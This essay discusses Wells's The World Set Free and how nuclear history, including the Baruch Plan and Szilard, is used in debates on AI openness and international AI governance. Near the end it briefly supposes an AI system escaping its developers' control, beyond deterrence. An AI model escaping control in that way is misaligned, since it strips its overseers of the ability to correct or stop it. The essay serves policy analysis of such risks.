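Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government might ban nuclear physics, but the expelled students would speculate about the reason until some of them worked it out. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide them. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, the survivors live without glass or electricity, and the police raid homes and execute people on the spot for having forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version,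 factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb. *The New Phase* describes almost the same alternative to world government, in which civilisation destroys itself until it can no longer make the apparatus.

The plutonium or enriched uranium in a real bomb is scarce enough for governments to guard it and inspectors to count it. Laboratories can often work out from a sample what sort of reactor or plant it came from, which helps deterrence because deterrence depends on knowing whom to punish. An anonymous attack like that of the Balkan aeroplane would be very hard to deter, and so would a bomber who did not mind dying.

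Bostrom distinguishes two dangers that Wells treats as one. Some form of global governance is the remedy if powerful states have reasons to strike first. If individuals can destroy cities, police must be able to stop nearly all of them, and a world government that couldn't do this would fail too. Separate states could in theory each do this policing at home, but in practice a single careless state would endanger all the others, so easily made bombs would be a powerful argument for a common authority.

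They would also require a much harsher world state than the one Wells describes. By the end of the novel, the government meets for about a day a year and mostly approves the work of its committees. The narrator never explains what stops a citizen from building Carolinum apparatus in a shed.

Bostrom leaves open whether some future invention will be as dangerous as this, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none will. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts the common claim that small groups are becoming more destructive. He has not seen a data series that shows such a trend for bombs, germs, hacking or the other usual examples. This is a better objection to Wells than to Bostrom, because Wells says that destruction was steadily becoming easier, and that trend ought to be visible in the data. Bostrom's argument requires only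 one unlucky discovery, and past data might show no sign of it.

### Would governments agree to it?

In his 1921 preface Wells still held that science had made separate sovereign states impossible, but he admitted that rulers had not undergone the "epidemic of sanity" he had imagined. Instead he saw the League of Nations in Geneva, without the United States or Russia, making "impotent gestures". He suggested that the disaster had been too small or too slow to produce the necessary shock. By then he found the idea of world government alive only in the labour movement, and he feared that this route would mean a long and bloody revolution that might achieve nothing.

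His explanation is hard to test, because he could say after any disaster that it had not been bad enough. The Second World War did not support it, because the war killed several times as many people as the First and ended with two atomic bombs, yet the victors founded the United Nations on the sovereign equality of its members.

There was, however, a serious attempt to put the dangerous technology under a shared international authority without abolishing individual states. In March 1946 American scientists published *One World or None*, a book of essays whose contributors included Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Szilard. That month the US government also released the Acheson–Lilienthal report, named after Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority. Oppenheimer did much of the thinking behind the report.

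The report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It rejected a simple ban backed by inspectors because a reactor makes plutonium whatever its owner intends, so inspectors would have to guess at motives. Under international ownership, a country that started mining uranium or building such a plant on its own would be giving a clear warning sign, whatever excuse it offered. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would not gain a monopoly.

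In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations. He added punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks. He also refused to give up the veto. In December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could do nothing without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

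Neither side would take the first risk. The Baruch Plan required Stalin to open his country to foreign inspectors and stop his bomb programme while the Americans kept their weapons. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what Stalin was doing. In the novel, Egbert solves this problem by giving up his crown first and trusting the others to follow. No great power came close to doing that in 1946, even though the Baruch Plan required governments to give up control of their uranium mines rather than their power to rule. The failure suggests Wells's world state was far out of reach. But "none" did not follow either, and governments later built a weaker system of inspection piece by piece.

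### Who would control the world government?

Even if rulers did agree to a world state, it might become a tyranny, and its subjects would have no other country to go to. Wells's own character Marcus Karenin, who designs the world state's schools, had a father who needed such a refuge and found it in London after Russia expelled him. Szilard needed one too when he fled from Hitler.

The narrator happily admits that the council was "of an extravagant illegality". It chooses new members by invitation and postpones its constitution indefinitely. It owns most of the world's atomic fuel and bases the currency on it. When agitators, especially in India, complain that the council overrides national customs and religious rules, the narrator concedes that they have a point.

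The council's answer is a world election. Every adult gets a vote, and ten huge constituencies choose fifty new members, who will serve for life. Voters can also recall a sitting member. If each constituency elects five members, about a sixth of the votes in any one of them, from less than 2 per cent of the world's voters, should be enough to remove one of the original rulers. Nobody is recalled, the council had recommended twenty-seven of the fifty winners, and its policy does not change. When a member who wants home rule for India asks how to introduce a bill, he learns that "Bills were not brought in".

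Wells defends the world government on the grounds that the shock of the war has made its rulers honest, that they protect free criticism, and that they soon have little left to do. None of this would restrain a later council that was less honest. Karenin is the most admired man in the world state, and in the last chapter he laughs with delight at the news that science will soon make it possible to choose the sex and qualities of children. He says that if "we" do not like some type of men or women, "we'll have no more of it", but he doesn't say who "we" are, and nobody asks him.

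In *The Open Conspiracy* (1928), Wells tried again to explain how such a government might work. In the version he later rewrote, he rejects a world parliament because people who speak so many languages could not govern by talking. He wants able and devoted groups to manage the world's affairs under "free, open, watchful criticism", which should be strong enough to replace whatever is failing without constantly interrupting. He gives no procedure for replacing anyone, so the critics would depend on the goodwill of the people they were criticising. He also allows that the outcome may be "systems of world control rather than a single world state", with separate bodies for health and communications, for example. This is more modest than Egbert's idea and much closer to Firmin's court with extended powers.

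## How is the novel used in arguments about artificial intelligence?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite nuclear history but only occasionally Wells's novel. The blogger Scott Alexander opens an essay with the novel and argues against giving dangerous AI to everyone. The columnist Kenan Malik also opens an essay with it, but he argues against leaving such AI to a few. The computer scientist Stuart Russell mentions the novel before telling the story of Rutherford and Szilard, which other writers tell without mentioning Wells.

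Neither the novel nor the Szilard story is common in academic work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and its discussion of them never mentions Wells. Three of the studies examine the years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test, and only one of those, by Katja Grace, is mainly about Szilard. Ten works discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, whose inspectors check nuclear material.

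### Bombs from a Model T

In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Alexander imagines that some elites of the 1910s and 1920s had taken Wells seriously. They fear that the first country with the bomb will rule the world, so they fund their own Manhattan Project in 1920. They learn from the project that a bomb needs uranium, which is so scarce that one country could control the supply, and this frightens them even more. Their physicists then invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from Model T engine parts, but a mistake in building it destroys half the planet. To prevent a monopoly, the elites send instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

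Alexander was criticizing OpenAI, which Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others had just founded with a promise to make its work available to everyone. Alexander argues that careful developers are slower than careless ones because they stop to test their systems. If the careful ones publish everything, the most careless person in the world determines how fast AI is developed. In Alexander's view, this would be disastrous if AI were hard to control and went from weak to superhuman very quickly, which he calls a "hard takeoff". If progress is slow and control is easy, he thinks openness is safe but not worth much, because governments will have time to restrain a company that grows too strong.

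Alexander slightly misreads the novel when he says Wells expected a world government to prevent anyone from ever using the bombs. In the book, the bombs burn nearly two hundred places first. Alexander also hardly needed the Model T, since Wells's fanatics and bandits can already make bombs with simple apparatus. His version resembles Bostrom's later example of an easily made bomb, except that well-meaning people hand out the instructions.

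The best reply is that AI can be used for defence and an atomic bomb can't. Altman made this point in an interview that Alexander quotes, saying that many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor. A thousand owners of atomic bombs cannot protect a city from one who uses his, but an AI that finds a security flaw can also help to fix it. The argument is less reassuring for biological weapons, where a defence may have to reach millions of people before it works.

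Alexander is also too relaxed about a single company gaining enormous power with an AI it does control. He writes, "So Google takes over the world? Fine," because he thinks even that is far better than extinction. He is right about that, but the choice also depends on how likely each outcome is. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely and corporate rule fairly likely could reasonably prefer openness.

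Progress since 2015 has been slower than a hard takeoff. Alexander's example of one was an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and proves the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. Mathematicians did prove it with AI in November 2026, but only after eleven years and many weaker models. Companies have also released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best of these are only months behind the best closed ones. They have not destroyed a hemisphere, though that doesn't prove that stronger ones will be safe. In a later post, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander sounds more divided. He thinks open weights might decide whether people are "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs", but also that they help criminals, especially now that AI is so good at hacking.

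### The "Egbert manoeuvre"

Malik (2024), in *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, quotes the same passage of Wells and the same interview with Musk and Altman. Malik thinks the novel is as much about the dangers of democracy as about the bomb. Wells wrote it when many educated people doubted whether working-class voters could be trusted with government, and his world state is a benign dictatorship that treats silence as consent. Malik calls it the "Egbert manoeuvre" to claim that a technology is so dangerous that a select few must control it, beyond democratic pressure.

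Malik's best evidence comes from emails that OpenAI published in March 2024, during Musk's lawsuit against it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had told Musk that as AI developed "it will make sense to start being less open", and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered "Yup." Malik doesn't mention that Sutskever was replying to a message that recommended Alexander's essay. It is hard to say how much the essay mattered, but OpenAI did become less open, as Alexander had wanted. This left a private company keeping the secrets, which is Malik's complaint.

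The argument is strongest as a point about evidence. People who say that a technology is too dangerous for the public often propose themselves as its guardians, and the public can't check the claim if the guardians also keep the evidence. The council in the novel also escapes this check, because it chooses most of its own members and puts off writing a constitution.

Malik's reading of Wells is one-sided, though. The novel's monarchs, generals and judges are no wiser than its crowds, and governments start the atomic war. The unemployed marchers appeal to somebody cleverer who turns out not to exist. Malik also leaves out Egbert's statement that the new government will invite any effective opposition to join it. That is a poor substitute for an election, but it makes Egbert sound less menacing.

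The best reply to Malik about AI is that secrecy and accountability are compatible. Elected governments keep their nuclear weapon designs secret, and few people think they should publish them. Similarly, a law could let independent inspectors examine a model that nobody is allowed to download. A company's warning may also be true even if the company profits from it.

Malik also says that the problems of AI are "not existential, but social", partly because he thinks superintelligent machines are a long way off and current models barely understand the world. Those two claims were easier to believe in March 2024 than they are after AI's results in mathematics in 2026. His worries about surveillance and concentrated power don't depend on them, and more capable AI makes both problems worse.

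### From "never" to sixteen hours

Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, compares AI researchers who dismiss the danger of losing control with physicists who denied that nuclear weapons were possible. He notes that Wells described atomic bombs in 1914, though the physics was not quite right, and that Soddy understood the risk. But Rutherford, he says, denied it until the night before Szilard thought of the chain reaction, so the official position "went from never to sixteen hours".

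The figure of sixteen hours is too exact, because the date of Szilard's idea is uncertain. Rutherford was also talking about power rather than weapons, and Szilard's idea had not yet produced either.

Russell doesn't think AI could go from "never" to reality the way nuclear energy did, because it needs more than one breakthrough. He points out that even nuclear physics took another five or six years to demonstrate a chain reaction. He worries that five or six years would be too short to learn how to control a superintelligent AI.

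Russell makes a better case with arguments that hold whether or not Rutherford made the "moonshine" remark. His 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* attacked a report by AI researchers that said superhuman robots were probably not even possible. The report gave no argument, and Russell asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. To those who said the problem was too distant, he replied that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. When to start depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives.

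### Did it help Szilard to be early?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published Grace's case study of Szilard in 2015. People had cited him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and successfully reduced the risk, and Grace set out to check. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her findings:

- **Prediction.** Szilard correctly foresaw the chain reaction, a bomb with thousands of times the force of any then in use, and the part such a weapon might play in a war against Germany.
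- **The patent.** It is unclear whether he wanted it to keep the idea secret or to interest the military, and it did neither.
- **Secrecy among physicists.** He persuaded colleagues to withhold many sensitive results, until Joliot-Curie's refusal largely ended the effort.
- **Germany.** He probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways things might have gone. It may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.
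- **The Einstein letter.** Like Wellerstein, Grace doubts that it sped up the American project.

Szilard's foresight was excellent, but he had modest influence because secrecy needed everybody's cooperation, and one laboratory in Paris could end it by publishing. MIRI goes too far in saying that Joliot-Curie's paper caused several powers to start weapons programmes, since the discovery of fission was already public and physicists elsewhere were looking for the same neutrons. The later secrecy may have been more useful. German physicists did not have Fermi's figure for graphite, got a discouraging result of their own, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce.

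Other researchers are more doubtful about secrecy. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because their ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind, leaving very little time for that work.

### Remembering the hits

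The novel and the Rutherford story have the same weakness as evidence. People remember forecasts that came true and denials that turned out wrong. The Russian news site Life.ru's *Танки, атомная бомба, интернет* (2026) ("Tanks, the atomic bomb, the internet") listed five of Wells's predictions, including the atomic bomb, for the 160th anniversary of his birth. Wells published about a hundred books. If a writer makes a hundred forecasts, each with a one-in-twenty chance of coming true, about five will come true, and a list of only those five will make the writer seem able to foresee the future.

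Readers also remember Rutherford because he was wrong. Physicists have rightly dismissed many perpetual-motion machines, but people don't retell those cases as warnings against saying "never". To learn how reliable warnings or denials are, one would have to collect all the similar ones and count how many proved right. Grace's study is a useful and careful check of one famous case, but people knew the case because Szilard's prediction had come true.

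The claim that "they laughed at Wells too" is not a reason to take AI risk seriously, but this does not weaken the actual arguments for doing so.

### Does AI resemble nuclear technology?

AI resembles Wells's invention more closely than it resembles the real nuclear technology of the 1940s.

| | Atomic energy in the novel | Nuclear technology in the 1940s | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main developers | Private companies | Governments | Private companies |
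| Everyday uses | Cars, aircraft, power stations | Almost none | Very many |
| Who can get it | Small bands, once the war begins | A few states | Anyone, if the developer releases the model |
| What inspectors could look for | Carolinum and the plant that makes it | Uranium, plutonium and large plants | Advanced chips and data centres |
| Can it act by itself? | No | No | Increasingly |

In the novel, atomic engines take over the economy before anybody drops an atomic bomb. A government that banned the technology would have had to give up its cars and power stations, and banning AI presents the same difficulty. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, list AI's economic importance among the reasons to be careful with the nuclear analogy. They add that more nuclear weapons bring little benefit once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas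 nobody can see a point at which more powerful AI would stop being worth having. That makes it harder for rivals to agree on a limit.

Copying is a bigger problem for AI than for Wells's atomic bombs or real ones, because a trained model can be copied and bomb material such as plutonium cannot. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take up a terabyte, which fits on a drive small enough to carry in a handbag.

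Running the model still takes hardware. Holding a terabyte in fast memory requires at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes each, which a small company could afford. Training the most advanced models takes many thousands of chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could hope to find those data centres, much as they look for uranium plants. Hatz describes several proposals of this kind, and one of the studies in the review suggests that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium, and controlling them does little about a model that somebody has already released.

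The last row of the table matters most to Alexander and Russell. Barring accidents, atomic bombs in both the novel and reality go off because people decide to use them, and fear of retaliation can deter people. If an AI system escaped its developers' control, there might be nobody to deter, and the country that won the race to build it might not control it. Governments that believed this would have a strong reason to cooperate, but the danger is harder to see than an atomic explosion.

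In reply to critics of the analogy, Hatz argues that it can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of reading nuclear history, and perhaps of reading Wells, but it doesn't justify copying an institution for AI just because it worked for uranium.

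### International control of AI

The historian Waqar Zaidi, in *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, describes how British and American campaigners tried to put first aviation and then atomic energy under international control. Wells helped to popularise the idea of international control of aviation in a later book, *The Shape of Things to Come*. Both efforts failed, though weaker forms of oversight followed. Many plans for a world air force relied on the air forces of particular countries, often the planner's own, flying under an international flag. Zaidi mentions AI only once, on the last page, so any lessons about AI are mostly the reader's inference.

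Zaidi and Dafoe look for lessons in the years from 1944 to 1951. They find that when people face a terrifying new technology, radical plans can win wide support, even from officials who normally think in terms of national power. But some of that support is cynical, and much of it fades. They think secrecy may do harm, and that governments muddle through rather than follow a grand strategy. They also think the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail, including mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. They warn that this is a single case and that one large shock might have changed the outcome, so the outcome is weaker evidence than the details of how people behaved.

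The legal scholar Simon Chesterman reviews Zaidi's book in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) and is more pessimistic. He sees no political appetite for an AI agency as elaborate as the nuclear one. When UN members adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, they didn't mention an agency and asked only for a proposal for a coordinating office. The UN is also badly suited to dealing with private companies, which now hold much of the power. Above all, Chesterman sees no evidence of harm from AI as visceral as Hiroshima, which Eisenhower could point to when he proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology in 1953. He worries that institutions that might have prevented the first real AI emergency could be set up too late to prevent even the second.

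In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that governments should reconsider an international monopoly on AI, the option closest to Wells's solution. They expect it to need less intrusive monitoring than other arrangements, though it might erode national sovereignty. They think it is too soon to tell whether it is more feasible than limiting the spread of AI or verifying an agreement between states. A blogger who reviewed the same history in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suspects that partial, targeted measures are far more practical than one powerful monopoly.

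The main proposals of 2026 are closer to the blogger's view. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

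Amodei and the letter's signatories want governments to act before a disaster and stay in place, whereas Wells's rulers act after one and abolish their own states. They are asking much less of governments, but have to persuade them before any cities have burned. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He meant that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain, which is close to Malik's complaint. Outside testers and resident evaluators would expose the companies to more scrutiny, so the plan isn't quite the Egbert manoeuvre. Still, rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow would protect them from competitors.
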